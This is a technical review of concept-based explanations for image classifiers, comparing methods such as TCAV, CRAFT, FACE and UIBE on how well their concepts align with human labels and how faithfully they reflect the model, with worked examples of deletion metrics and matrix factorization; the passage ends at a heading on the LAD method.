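# Learned concepts in image classifiers and whether they explain what the model does

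## What a concept explanation claims, and how the claim is tested

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra", "church" or "electric guitar". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the right class usually gets the highest score, but nobody writes down what a zebra looks like. Researchers therefore need separate methods to explain a picture's score. One common method produces a map of the pixels that influenced the score most. For a picture of a red sports car, the map may highlight the whole car. As Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) observe in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, the viewer still cannot tell whether the score depends on theTH object being a car, being red or being sporty.

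A concept explanation attributes a picture's score to visual properties. For example, it might attribute a high score for "zebra" to stripes and a mane. Early methods needed people to collect labelled example pictures for every property. Later methods find the properties with few or no such labels.

Anyone who offers a concept explanation claims both that the thing labelled, say, "striped" inside the network tracks stripes and that the network's output depends on that thing. Either claim can be true while the other is false, and most confusion about these methods comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for both.

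### Encoder, head and concept

*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025), which presents one of the discovery methods, treats a classifier f as two parts in sequence, f(x) = h(g(x)). The encoder g turns the image x into numbers called activations, and the head h turns the activations into class scores. In a convolutional network, the type that most of this work studies, the encoder ends in a grid with p numbers at each position, which describe that region of the image. Averaging over the positions leaves p numbers for the whole image. The head is usually a single linear layer, so each class score is a weighted sum of those p numbers. One can also split the network earlier, but Bhusal and colleagues split it just before the head because, they report, earlier layers correspond to edges and textures and deeper ones to recognizable parts.

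A concept can be a single unit, meaning one of the p activations, that rises when a curve appears, for example. It can also be a direction, which is a set of p weights, such as a large weight on unit 12, a smaller one on unit 40 and zero on the rest. Or it can be a score from a dedicated detector. A direction also yields a score, which measures how much of that direction an image's activations contain. Most work on concept discovery uses directions. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) attribute this to repeated observations that directions in activation space often correspond to meaningful features.

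### Where the concepts and their names come from

In supervised concept learning, people label images with the concept. The classic example is TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. A user collects pictures of stripes and random other pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the model's activations on the two sets. The classifier gives the "striped" direction in the model's activation space.

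Unsupervised methods look for recurring patterns in a classifier's activations on unlabelled images, either by clustering the activations or by splitting them into a small number of components. A person may then name a component after looking at the image patches where it is strongest.

Weakly supervised methods lie between these. Nobody labels the images with concepts, yet words or labels enter by another door: a list of attributes for each class, annotations from a different dataset, or a vision-language model. CLIP, the usual choice, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that place pictures and phrases in one shared space. The similarity of picture and phrase is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

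s = (v_image · v_text) / (‖v_image‖ ‖v_text‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, use it like this. A large language model proposes phrases for a class, for "cat" perhaps "pointy ears", "green eyes" and "whiskers". Their program then draws a small red circle at one grid position after another and compares each marked picture with "a photo of pointy ears". The result is a map of where the ears are, and no human has annotated anything. The map comes from CLIP, however, and the classifier under study had no part in making it. Whether that classifier has anything corresponding to pointy ears remains to be shown.

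Concept explanations also differ in whether the concepts are built into the model. A post-hoc explanation leaves a trained classifier unchanged. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) sets out the standard design for building concepts in, in which the model first predicts concept scores from the image and then predicts the class from those scores alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a bottleneck model as m detectors, each of which outputs the probability that its concept is present, and a front-end model that maps the m values to a label. If the front end is linear, the scores and their weights provide the explanation without a separate explanation method.

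The design also lets a user intervene: if the detector for dots misses them, the user can correct its score by hand, and the front end recomputes the class. Koh and colleagues found that corrections may not help when a model learns concepts and classes together and training puts too little weight on getting the concepts right. They also found that two models with similar accuracy on classes and on concepts can respond quite differently to the same corrections.

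In a bottleneck model with no path around the concept layer, the concept scores affect the output by construction, but this guarantee covers only the bottleneck model. Akash and colleagues object that when a team trains a new concept-based head to explain an ordinary classifier it has already deployed, the team is explaining a different model.

### Alignment and faithfulness

Marconato and colleagues describe both claims in one framework based on causal models. Certain factors in the world produce an image, which a machine and a person both receive. The machine turns the image into an internal representation M, such as the activations before the head, and a post-hoc method extracts concepts Ĥ from M. The person turns the image into their own concepts H, such as "colour" or "shape", which are the ones that words refer to. Alignment is a property of the map from H to Ĥ, and faithfulness is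 a property of the map between M and Ĥ. Marconato and colleagues call the two properties orthogonal, meaning that a set of concepts can be aligned with the person's but unfaithful to the model, or faithful but misaligned.

Their definition of alignment rests on a thought experiment. Give the person one knob for each of their own concepts, and let them watch the machine's concepts while they turn the knobs. In the simplest case, where each knob turns without moving the others, the machine's concepts are aligned if each one can be written as

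Ĥ_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j),

where π(j) picks out a single human concept, N_j is independent noise, and μ_j on average only rises or only falls as that concept increases. The formula contains two requirements. A machine concept may respond to one knob only, whatever happens to the rest, so a score that blends colour and shape fails. It must also respond in a way that a person can follow. A score that depends on size alone but scrambles the order of sizes fails too, although by the usual definition it counts as disentangled, meaning that it carries information about no more than one factor. Reversing or rescaling a concept does no harm, and neither do several copies of it.

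They say less about faithfulness. If the map from M to Ĥ is invertible, no information is lost, and they regard this as a solid basis for faithful explanation. Bhusal and colleagues use a narrower sense, as do most experiments on classifiers, in which an explanation is faithful if the concepts it highlights are those the model uses to make its predictions. An explanation can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose the activations encode the colour of a car, but the head gives colour a weight of zero. An invertible map preserves the colour even though it has no influence on the class. To explain what a classifier does, an explanation must be faithful in the narrower sense.

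All four combinations of the two properties occur, or easily could:

- *Aligned and faithful.* Leemann and colleagues describe a network that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. A concept explanation pointed to "darkness", and most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns in the data turned out to have dark backgrounds. The word fits and, on their account, the dependence is real. It is also a bad reason, which faithfulness does nothing to exclude.
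- *Aligned but unfaithful.* For a classifier of faces with the class "gray hair", an earlier method called CRAFT picked out the hair. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network in fact relied on facial features. If they are right, "hair" was a perfectly good name for something that did not drive the prediction.
- *Faithful but misaligned.* Akash and colleagues followed the leading component that the FACE method found for electric guitars and saw it settle on a different region in each picture. Deleting FACE's components hurts the classifier badly, so they matter. Someone who looked at one picture and wrote down "fretboard" would have misnamed a thing the classifier does use.
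- *Neither.* Imagine a component that captures differences in lighting between photographs of churches, which somebody labels "steeple" after a glance at three patches, and to which the head gives no weight.

Testing alignment requires an outside reference, because nothing in the network fixes what "steeple" means. The usual test compares concept scores with human labels. Marconato and colleagues think this is insufficient, since a score can match its labels and still carry extra information about other things, a fault known as leakage. They prefer to change one human concept at a time and measure how little each machine concept responds to changes in human concepts other than its own. Separately, they would use rank correlation to check that larger changes in a concept go with larger changes in its score. This requires data with controlled factors, which real photographs seldom provide.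 The reference concepts must also suit the audience, since a term like "intraepithelial" helps a doctor but not a patient. Labels from an online repository or a language model may not suit either.

### What ties a concept to words, and what ties it to the classifier

Training can target each property separately. An alignment loss penalizes concepts for departing from an outside reference, which can be human labels, class descriptions, or similarities from CLIP. The joint bottleneck model in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses one by adding the error in predicting the concept labels to the error in predicting the class. A hard constraint can serve the same purpose. Akash and colleagues, for example, fix the concept scores to CLIP's maps and learn only the directions.

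A fidelity term penalizes concepts for departing from the classifier's own predictions. FACE offers a clean example. Let A be the table of activations, with one row per image, and let U and W be the concept scores and concept directions whose product UWᵀ is supposed to reproduce A. The method minimizes

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL( h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ) ).

The first part measures how badly the concepts reconstruct the activations. The second, the fidelity term, passes both the original and the reconstructed activations through the head, converts the class scores to probabilities p and q, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two agree. λ sets the weight of the fidelity term. The objective uses neither words nor the true classes, so if the classifier is wrong about a picture, the fidelity term rewards concepts that reproduce the mistake. The class error of a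 bottleneck model is instead measured against the correct class, not the output of an existing classifier.

Researchers test what a term contributes by ablation, which means removing it and fitting the method again. Removing the fidelity term shows whether concepts that only reconstruct the activations would preserve the classifier's behaviour anyway. Removing the alignment loss shows whether the concepts would match their names without being trained to, but only if the experimenter measures the match. Often the reported number is class accuracy, which doesn't measure it. Marconato and colleagues point out that when the layers that extract the concepts are flexible enough, a predictor built on uninterpretable concepts can be exactly as accurate as one built on interpretable ones. We should therefore expect accuracy to stay the same after such an ablation, whether or not the concepts matched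 their names.

### Why one reconstruction admits many sets of concepts

A method without labels has to get its concepts from the activations alone, and the activations do not determine them. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), most unsupervised methods come down to the same factorization of the activation table into scores and directions and differ only in the constraints they put on the two factors. Without constraints the answer is never unique. For any invertible matrix R,

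UWᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Wᵀ),

so the scores UR with the directions R⁻¹Wᵀ reproduce the activations exactly as well as U and Wᵀ did.

Take two images and an encoder with two activations. The first image has activations (2, 2), the second (1, 2). Each row of this table reconstructs both images without error:

| Concept set | Directions | Scores for image 1 | Scores for image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
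| B | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| C | (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 0) | 2 and −2 | 2 and 0 |

The matrix R with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) converts set A into set B. Both sets describe the same numbers, but the first image contains one concept under A and equal amounts of two concepts under B.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which requires every score and every direction to be zero or positive, eliminates set C but not A or B. Preferring sparsity, meaning few non-zero entries, doesn't settle the choice between those two. Set A has sparser scores, with three non-zero entries against four, and B has sparser directions, with two against three, so the choice depends on whether the preference applies to scores or directions. In an example this small, making the scores as sparse as possible would favour treating each image as its own concept. That isn't possible with thousands of images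 and 25 concepts, a typical number in this work, but there can still be several factorizations to choose from.

A fidelity term, which measures consistency with the classifier's predictions, can't distinguish between A, B and C, because it depends on U and W only through the product UWᵀ, which is identical for all three. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that this consistency helps to tell useful concepts from spurious ones, but the term can only favour one reconstruction over another. Among concept sets that share a reconstruction, the result depends on the constraints and on where the optimization starts. For the ImageNet class "golf", Bhusal and colleagues compared random starting values with a structured start based on a matrix decomposition. With the structured start, a measure of how stable the directions were across subsets of the data rose from 0.64 to 0.84, and the deletion score explained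 below rose from 0.39 to 0.92. The structured start also gave a much better reconstruction, so this is not purely a comparison of equivalent solutions, but it shows how much the results can depend on the starting values, which few readers would think to ask about.

The best-known general result, from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019), concerns models that learn underlying factors of variation from scratch. Suppose there are at least two factors z and they are independent, so that their joint density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent standard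 normal variables, so are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, and each of these mixes both originals. The theorem extends this to distributions without rotational symmetry. Since the mixed and unmixed factors can generate the same images with the same frequencies, no procedure can determine from the images alone which set it has found.

The theorem shows that unsupervised disentanglement requires assumptions about both the model and the data, which is a narrower claim than that it is impossible. The theorem covers arbitrary generative models with independent factors, and Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that well-chosen assumptions can exploit. Their experiments suggest that the assumptions then in use were not enough. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven datasets, and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than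 the choice of method. They also found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels. The same difficulty applies to post-hoc factorizations of a classifier, although the numerical results do not carry over because none of the models was of that kind.

Leemann and colleagues work out which assumptions would be enough for a post-hoc method to succeed. They suppose that the activations are a linear mixture of true components, and count a method as successful if it recovers those components up to order and scale. Principal component analysis succeeds if the components are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie at right angles in activation space. Independent component analysis doesn't need the right angles, but it needs full statistical independence and at most one normally distributed component. Visual concepts rarely meet these conditions. For example, the colour of a bird's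 wing is correlated with the colour of its head, and darkness is correlated with jack-o'-lanterns. For dependent components, Leemann and colleagues propose using the way images are composed, such as the fact that a small change in the beak and a small change in the wing alter different pixels. They can then prove recovery, but the proof relies on this assumption about images and a further one about encoders.

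### Deleting and inserting concepts

To test faithfulness, experimenters alter the concepts and measure how the model's output changes. Concept deletion (C-Del) removes concepts from the activations in order of claimed importance and measures how far accuracy falls. Concept insertion (C-Ins) starts from blank activations and adds the concepts back in the same order.

Suppose four concepts add 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 to the score of the correct class, and the strongest rival class always scores 3. With all four concepts present, the correct class wins by 7.5 to 3.

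| Concepts deleted | Score left, largest first | Correct class wins | Score left, smallest first | Correct class wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | yes | 7 | yes |
| 2 | 1.5 | no | 6 | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | no | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | no | 0 | no |

Deleting the largest concepts first gives accuracy drops of 0, 1, 1 and 1 over the four steps, with a mean of 0.75. The reverse order gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25. A higher C-Del therefore means that the explanation ranked the influential concepts first. For insertion, the largest concept alone beats the rival class by 4 to 3, so accuracy is 1 from the first step. Inserting the smallest concepts first, it takes three concepts for the correct class to win.

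Akash and colleagues describe insertion as a test of whether concepts are sufficient for a decision and deletion as a test of whether they are necessary. The example shows why both tests are useful. The largest concept is sufficient, because it produces the decision alone, but not necessary, because the other three produce the same decision without it.

The same four concepts scored 0.75 in one order and 0.25 in another, so the score depends on the ranking as well as the concepts. This is less of a problem just before a linear head, where the concepts' contributions add up. Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) that several standard importance measures find the best order there for their versions of both tests. Even so, two concept sets that reconstruct an image equally well can get different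 deletion scores. In the factorization example, deleting the strongest concept of set A from the first image leaves activations (0, 0), while deleting either concept of set B leaves half of them in place. The concepts' names don't affect either test, and swapping the labels "striped" and "pointed beak" would leave both scores unchanged, so a high C-Del cannot support a claim of alignment.

Published values also depend on how the scores are calculated. Bhusal and colleagues divide the sum of the drops by the number of concepts plus one, which turns 0.75 and 0.25 into 0.60 and 0.20 and caps C-Del at about 0.96 for 25 concepts. For C-Ins they take the area under the accuracy curve from the blank start, which gives 0.875 for the good order above and 0.375 for the bad one. With 25 concepts and a blank start that the classifier gets wrong, the maximum is 0.98, which leaves almost no room for differences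 between methods that score around 0.97. Fel and colleagues plot the model's score as concepts are removed, so a lower deletion value is better. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) also uses the class score rather than accuracy, and defines insertion as deletion in reverse, so its second curve adds no information to the first. In a real classifier, the rival class's score would not stay at 3 either, because removing a concept changes the scores of all classes. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) rejects deletion tests altogether, arguing that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and may leave activations that no real image would produce.

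## Factoring a trained classifier's activations: CRAFT and FACE

TCAV can show that a classifier depends on stripes only if somebody has thought of stripes and collected pictures of them. ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes this requirement by finding concepts in the classifier's activations. It cuts the images of one class into segments, enlarges each segment, and fills the space around it with a constant value. It then clusters the classifier's activations for these segments, treating each cluster as a concept.

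*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) describes several weaknesses of this procedure. A segment can belong to only one cluster, so a patch of zebra leg cannot count as both "striped" and "leg". The filling around the segments may bias the activations, and removing stray background clusters relies on heuristics. ICE (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaced clustering with matrix factorization, which lets a region contain several concepts in different amounts. Fel, Picard and colleagues object that ICE ties concepts to places, so that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as two concepts. Their method, CRAFT, keeps the factorization but changes its input and adds a new way to rank the results.

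### How CRAFT finds and ranks concepts

CRAFT starts with the images that the classifier assigns to a class, correctly or not. Fel, Picard and colleagues include the mistakes because correct predictions alone can hide biases and failures. CRAFT cuts crops from these images and enlarges them to full size, which avoids ACE's filling and suits classifiers trained on crops. The encoder turns each crop into activations, and averaging these over positions gives one row of p numbers per crop.

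Non-negative matrix factorization then looks for the two tables that solve

min ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

As before, U holds the concept scores and W the concept directions, but A now has one row per crop instead of one per image. With 10,000 crops, 25 concepts and the 512 activations of ResNet-34, a common convolutional network, the factorization replaces 5.12 million activations with 250,000 scores and 12,800 direction weights. Most convolutional networks set negative activations to zero, so A contains no negative entries. U and W have none either, so concepts can be added but not subtracted. For example, the factorization can represent a crop of a zebra's head as "stripes" plus "ears", but not as "horse" minus "brown".

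No known algorithm efficiently finds the best pair of tables in general. But when one table is fixed, finding the other is a convex problem, which a solver can handle reliably. The solver therefore alternates between the two tables and ends at a local minimum, which may depend on where it started. To score a new image, it keeps W fixed and computes only that image's row of U.

A late layer may merge properties that a person would separate. CRAFT therefore includes a recursive step that takes the 10% of crops that score highest on a concept and factorizes their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues tested this by showing people five crops and asking them to find the one that came from a different concept of the same class. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Volunteers without machine-learning training were correct in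 61% of trials for the original concepts and 67% for the sub-concepts. Experts went from 70% to 75%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies the concept scores by random numbers, rebuilds the activations, and passes them through the rest of the network. The total Sobol index of concept i is the share of the output's variance that involves its multiplier Mᵢ:

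Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ) ] / Var(Y).

The index measures how much the output Y still varies when every multiplier except Mᵢ is held constant, averaged over the values of the others. In the earlier example, four concepts add 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 to a class score. If the multipliers are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, each concept's variance is proportional to the square of its contribution, and the indices are 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. Squaring overstates the leading concept's dominance, since it supplies only 53% of the score. It also discards the sign, so a concept that lowered the score by 4 would get the same index as one that raised it by 4.

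The total index includes interactions between concepts, which matter if the network is split at an earlier layer and non-linear layers follow. If the output were the product of two multipliers, each would get an index of 4/7, and the sum would exceed 1 because both indices include the interaction. Fel, Picard and colleagues compared this ranking with TCAV's, which uses the derivative of the output along the concept direction. They found that the model's output changed faster when they removed or added concepts in Sobol order than in TCAV's order.

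The CRAFT paper also tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's behaviour. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output on new images. In a task with huskies and wolves, where the model was biased, participants with CRAFT's explanations reached 95.5% accuracy in the last of three sessions, compared with 84.1% for the best pixel map, 72.7% for ACE and 62.9% for no explanation. CRAFT's advantage was small for fossil leaves. For two species of fox, its users scored 49.4%, lower than the 58.8% for people without an explanation. To do well in this test, people need concepts that they can recognize and that affect the model's output, so the results partly reflect both alignment and faithfulness but don't measure either separately.

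### What FACE adds

CRAFT factorizes the activations without using the classifier's head. It uses the head only in the Sobol step, after the concepts are fixed. FACE, which Bhusal and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, keeps CRAFT's crops, factorization and Sobol ranking, but adds a fidelity term to the factorization objective. This term is λ times the KL divergence between the predictions on the original and the reconstructed activations.

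A small example shows why reconstruction error can be a poor guide to predictions. Suppose an image has activations (1, 5) and the head computes

zebra = 20a₁ + a₂ and horse = a₂ + 19.

Zebra wins by 25 to 24, which corresponds to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

| Activations | Squared error | Zebra score | Horse score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5), original | 0 | 25 | 24 | 0 |
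| (0.9, 5) | 0.01 | 23 | 24 | 0.46 |
| (1, 2) | 9 | 22 | 21 | 0 |

An error of 0.1 in the first activation changes the prediction from zebra to horse, while an error of 3 in the second leaves it unchanged because it lowers both class scores equally. Plain NMF would still favour the reconstruction with the first error, (0.9, 5), because its squared error is 900 times smaller. With the fidelity term, that reconstruction's total is 0.005 + 0.46λ, against 4.5 for the other, so the other has the lower total only when λ exceeds about 9.7.

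Bhusal and colleagues conclude from a similar argument that a low reconstruction error "offers no control over predictions". That claim is too strong. The head is fixed and linear, so a class score can't change by more than the reconstruction error times the length of that class's weight vector, and a small enough error guarantees a small change. Akash and colleagues rely on this bound when they leave the fidelity term out of their method.

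### The comparison on ImageNet

For the main comparison, Bhusal and colleagues took ten dissimilar ImageNet classes, including church, French horn and tench, and 10,000 images that ResNet-34 classified correctly. By leaving out the misclassified images they made any change in the predictions easy to see, but they also left out the failures that CRAFT's designers wanted to include. Every method produced 25 concepts per class. These are averages over five runs:

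| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | C-Ins | C-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

ICE reconstructs the activations best but has the worst deletion score, which supports the claim that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee faithfulness. If a classifier's accuracy stayed perfect and then dropped to zero at a single step, FACE's score would correspond to a drop at about the third deletion, CRAFT's at about the sixth and ICE's at about the thirteenth. Akash and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with FACE, later found the same order over 500 ImageNet classes, with C-Del values of 0.545 for ICE, 0.808 for CRAFT and 0.939 for FACE.

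A C-Del score measures how far accuracy falls from its level on the reconstructed activations, so a poor reconstruction limits the score. For the class "train" in COCO, another image collection, CRAFT's reconstruction kept only 40% of the predictions correct, so its average drop could not exceed 0.4, however well it ranked its concepts. Part of FACE's lead on such classes comes from more accurate predictions on its reconstructions rather than from better identifying which concepts matter. Work on a method called SURF examines whether removing concepts in this way is a sound test.

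### Does the fidelity term produce the gain?

Bhusal and colleagues varied λ from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10¹⁵. They report that a small penalty, such as 10⁻⁵, clearly improves C-Ins and C-Del on ImageNet and COCO, while values above about 1,000 sharply reduce both and harm accuracy on ImageNet. At high values, results for the church and chainsaw classes get worse, but those for parachute and English springer barely change. On four classes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the scores kept improving up to about 10⁵ with no loss of accuracy. They suggest this is because four class probabilities are easier to match than ImageNet's thousand.

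A second set of measurements on ImageNet makes the benefit of the small penalty hard to explain. These measurements are the KL divergence itself and the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities, which can be at most 2.

| λ | Mean KL divergence | Mean change in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ (five values) | 0.302 | 0.532 |
| 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.713 |
| 10 | 0.466 | 0.769 |
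| 10⁵ | 1.744 | 1.545 |

Neither figure changes in the third decimal place as λ rises from 10⁻²⁵, which is effectively zero, to 10⁻⁵. This is probably because the fidelity term is still too small to matter. Even if the reconstruction error is averaged over all activations, it contributes roughly 100,000 times as much to the objective at λ = 10⁻⁵. The divergence of 0.302 is also worse than both CRAFT's 0.240 and FACE's own 0.220 in the main comparison, which used the same network, number of images and number of concepts. Bhusal and colleagues do not explain why FACE's two results differ.

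At larger values of λ the divergence rises, which cannot happen if the optimization works properly. Let E and K be the reconstruction error and divergence of the best solution at λ, and E′ and K′ those of the best solution at a larger λ′. Each is the best for its own weight, so

E + λK ≤ E′ + λK′ and E′ + λ′K′ ≤ E + λ′K.

Adding the two gives (λ′ − λ)(K′ − K) ≤ 0, so K′ cannot exceed K, and a heavier penalty cannot increase the divergence. The rise therefore means that the optimizer failed to find good solutions, as Bhusal and colleagues suspect for large λ. It is weak evidence about whether strong fidelity is itself harmful.

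An effect of the fidelity term should be easiest to see on CelebA, where the preferred λ was 10⁵. The divergence did fall there, from 0.110 for CRAFT to 0.021 for FACE, but C-Del rose only from 0.604 to 0.635, a difference smaller than the variation between CRAFT's own runs. FACE's large gains in C-Del came on ImageNet and COCO, where the preferred λ was 10⁻⁵. However, when Bhusal and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference in class scores, C-Del on ImageNet fell from 0.891 to 0.824, which should not have happened if the fidelity term had no influence. They do not state which λ they used for the replacement, so this result is difficult to reconcile with the unchanged divergence.

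Another candidate is the structured starting point, NNDSVD, which more than doubled the deletion score for "golf" and cut the divergence for that class from 1.49 to 0.09. In the measurements above, no value of λ brought the mean divergence below 0.302. NNDSVD sets the first direction to the leading singular vector of the activation table, which for non-negative data usually lies close to the average activation. If the direction stays near there during fitting, FACE's leading concept mostly represents the average activation for the class. Deleting it would remove most of the evidence for the class and produce a high C-Del.

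The sparsity scores fit this explanation. Bhusal and colleagues measure how concentrated importance is with a Gini index, which for 25 concepts reaches its maximum of 0.96 when a single concept has all of it. For "golf" they report 0.95, which is possible only if one concept has more than 80% of the total importance. They consider this concentration desirable because short explanations are easier to follow. Sobol indices exaggerate it by squaring, but when one of 25 concepts has nearly all the importance, a user may learn little more from the list than from the class name. Running plain NMF from the same starting point, with λ at exactly zero, would help separate the two influences on C-Del.

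### What Pinsker's inequality guarantees

The theoretical case for FACE rests on Pinsker's inequality. If p and q are the class probabilities before and after reconstruction, then

‖p − q‖₁ ≤ √(2 · KL(p‖q)).

The left side is the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The inequality is correct, and a small divergence does limit how much the predictions can change. At the measured divergence of 0.302, the limit is 0.777 and the actual average change is 0.532. The reconstruction therefore preserves the top class but still makes a considerable change to the predictions, moving about 27 percentage points of probability from some classes to others.

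The inequality does not constrain the individual concepts, because p and q depend on U and W only through their product. For example, concept set A describes the earlier image, with activations (2, 2), using one concept, while set B uses two. Suppose the class score is a₁ + a₂ and the rival class always scores 1.5. Both sets reconstruct the image perfectly, so the divergence is zero and the bound guarantees identical predictions. However, deleting the leading concept leaves a score of 0 with set A, which loses to the rival, and 2 with set B, which still wins. The bound applies at the reconstruction, whereas C-Del measures predictions after a concept is removed, at activations that the fidelity term does not include. FACE's deletion scores are therefore purely empirical results.

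Bhusal and colleagues also claim that the fidelity term makes the classifier behave almost linearly around the reconstruction, so that changes to concept scores have predictable effects. Matching two predictions at one point does not have this effect. The class scores are already linear in the concept scores, and the only non-linear step, converting class scores to probabilities, has a slope that depends only on the probabilities. For the zebra with probability 0.73, that slope is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20 per unit of difference between the two class scores, with or without the fidelity term.

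The theory and the metrics also don't address alignment. Bhusal and colleagues ran no human evaluation and acknowledge that it is unknown how the KL term affects people's understanding of the concepts. For rabbits, they describe CRAFT's leading concept as "head" and FACE's as "fur (body)", but these names come from looking at the crops. Nobody has repeated CRAFT's intruder or prediction tests with FACE's concepts, so FACE's higher C-Del is no reason to think that users would learn more from it.

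### Adding the classifier's output to a search for readable directions

A separate line of work measures alignment directly and has tested whether information from the classifier's output improves it. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) looks for concepts across a whole layer instead of one class at a time. Its method, UIBE, rotates the axes of the activation space. Every rotation preserves the activations exactly, so reconstruction error is the same for all of them. UIBE therefore chooses a rotation by sparsity, on the assumption that a small patch of an image usually shows very few of all possible concepts.

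Each new axis wᵢ has a threshold bᵢ and acts as a detector that fires on a patch x when wᵢ · x exceeds bᵢ. Training uses images without their labels and searches for axes and thresholds such that only a few detectors fire on each patch, those that fire do so with high confidence, and every detector fires on some patches.

*Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) adds a classification loss. The method computes how far each patch lies above each detector's threshold and moves it back by that distance along the detector's axis, so that roughly no detector still fires. The rest of the network then classifies the altered image, and the loss is lowest when the network is maximally uncertain between the classes. If the detectors have captured what the network uses, removing everything they detect should leave it with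 no basis for a decision. Unlike FACE's KL term, this loss is computed from predictions made after the concepts are removed, and it can distinguish one rotation from another. However, the method removes all detected concepts together, so an irrelevant detector can go unnoticed if another is influential.

To measure alignment, they use Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked objects, parts, materials and other properties pixel by pixel. They give each detector the label whose marked regions best overlap the places where the detector fires. The overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area, so 1 is a perfect match. The main score, S², adds up the best overlap for each distinct label on held-out images, so it rises when detectors match their labels more closely or cover more labels. For a network trained on video actions, they use a version of Broden with action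 labels.

| Network and task | Original units | UIBE | UIBE with classification loss | Gain over UIBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, scenes | 18.26 | 28.39 | 31.53 | 11% |
| VGG16, ImageNet objects | 11.86 | 11.69 | 12.11 | 4% |
| ResNet50, video actions | 16.24 | 18.47 | 26.94 | 46% |

The gains here are calculated from the scores, and the published percentages for the first two networks (11.6% and 2.9%) differ slightly. Agreement with human labels improved in all three networks, but for VGG16 the result is barely better than for the original, unrotated units.

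The comparison is also not a clean ablation, because Doumanoglou and colleagues simplified the term that keeps detectors from staying inactive and changed how training represents margins and thresholds. For two of the networks, they chose the weights of the loss terms by maximizing S² on labelled images, so human annotations influenced the result even though the fitting itself did not use them. This objection applies less to ResNet50, which shows the largest gain, because they reused the ResNet18 settings without further tuning.

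As agreement improved, the detectors' labels shifted towards actions and scenes. In the action network, the number of distinct action concepts rose from 73 to 120, while distinct textures fell from 39 to 25. In the scene network, distinct scenes rose from 110 to 135 and objects fell from 53 to 46. Doumanoglou and colleagues regard the shift as plausible for networks trained on scenes and actions. But a "kitchen" detector in a scene classifier comes close to restating the prediction, and "oven" or "sink" would better explain why the network predicted "kitchen". A loss that pulls directions towards the output can raise agreement with human words by favouring words for the output itself.

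*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) presents a later version of the method that also measures influence on the predictions. It learns two directions per concept. One is used to measure how strongly the concept is present, and the other shows how the activations change when the concept is added. In a synthetic test with three known concepts, removing the loss that links the two directions did not stop the detectors from finding the right patches perfectly, but the error in the concept scores, which estimate how much of each concept a patch contains, rose from 0.06 to 0.31.

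On the scene classifier with 384 directions, this version matched human labels best, with an S² of 28.0, compared with 17.4 for NMF and 5.6 for principal component analysis. The order reverses for average influence on the network's output, which Doumanoglou and colleagues measure by shifting the activations along each direction and recording how consistently the class probabilities respond. Principal components scored 0.73, NMF 0.68 and the new directions 0.58. Some of this difference may reflect breadth, because a direction that mixes several concepts can affect many classes at once. On the average patch, 1.3 of the new detectors fire, compared with about two for NMF and seven for principal components.

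## Fixing the names before the factorization: LAD

Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which Akash and colleagues published in July 2026, starts with a list of phrases and then looks for a direction in the classifier's activations for each one. CRAFT, FACE and the basis methods instead find the directions first and attach words to them afterwards.

### From phrases to directions

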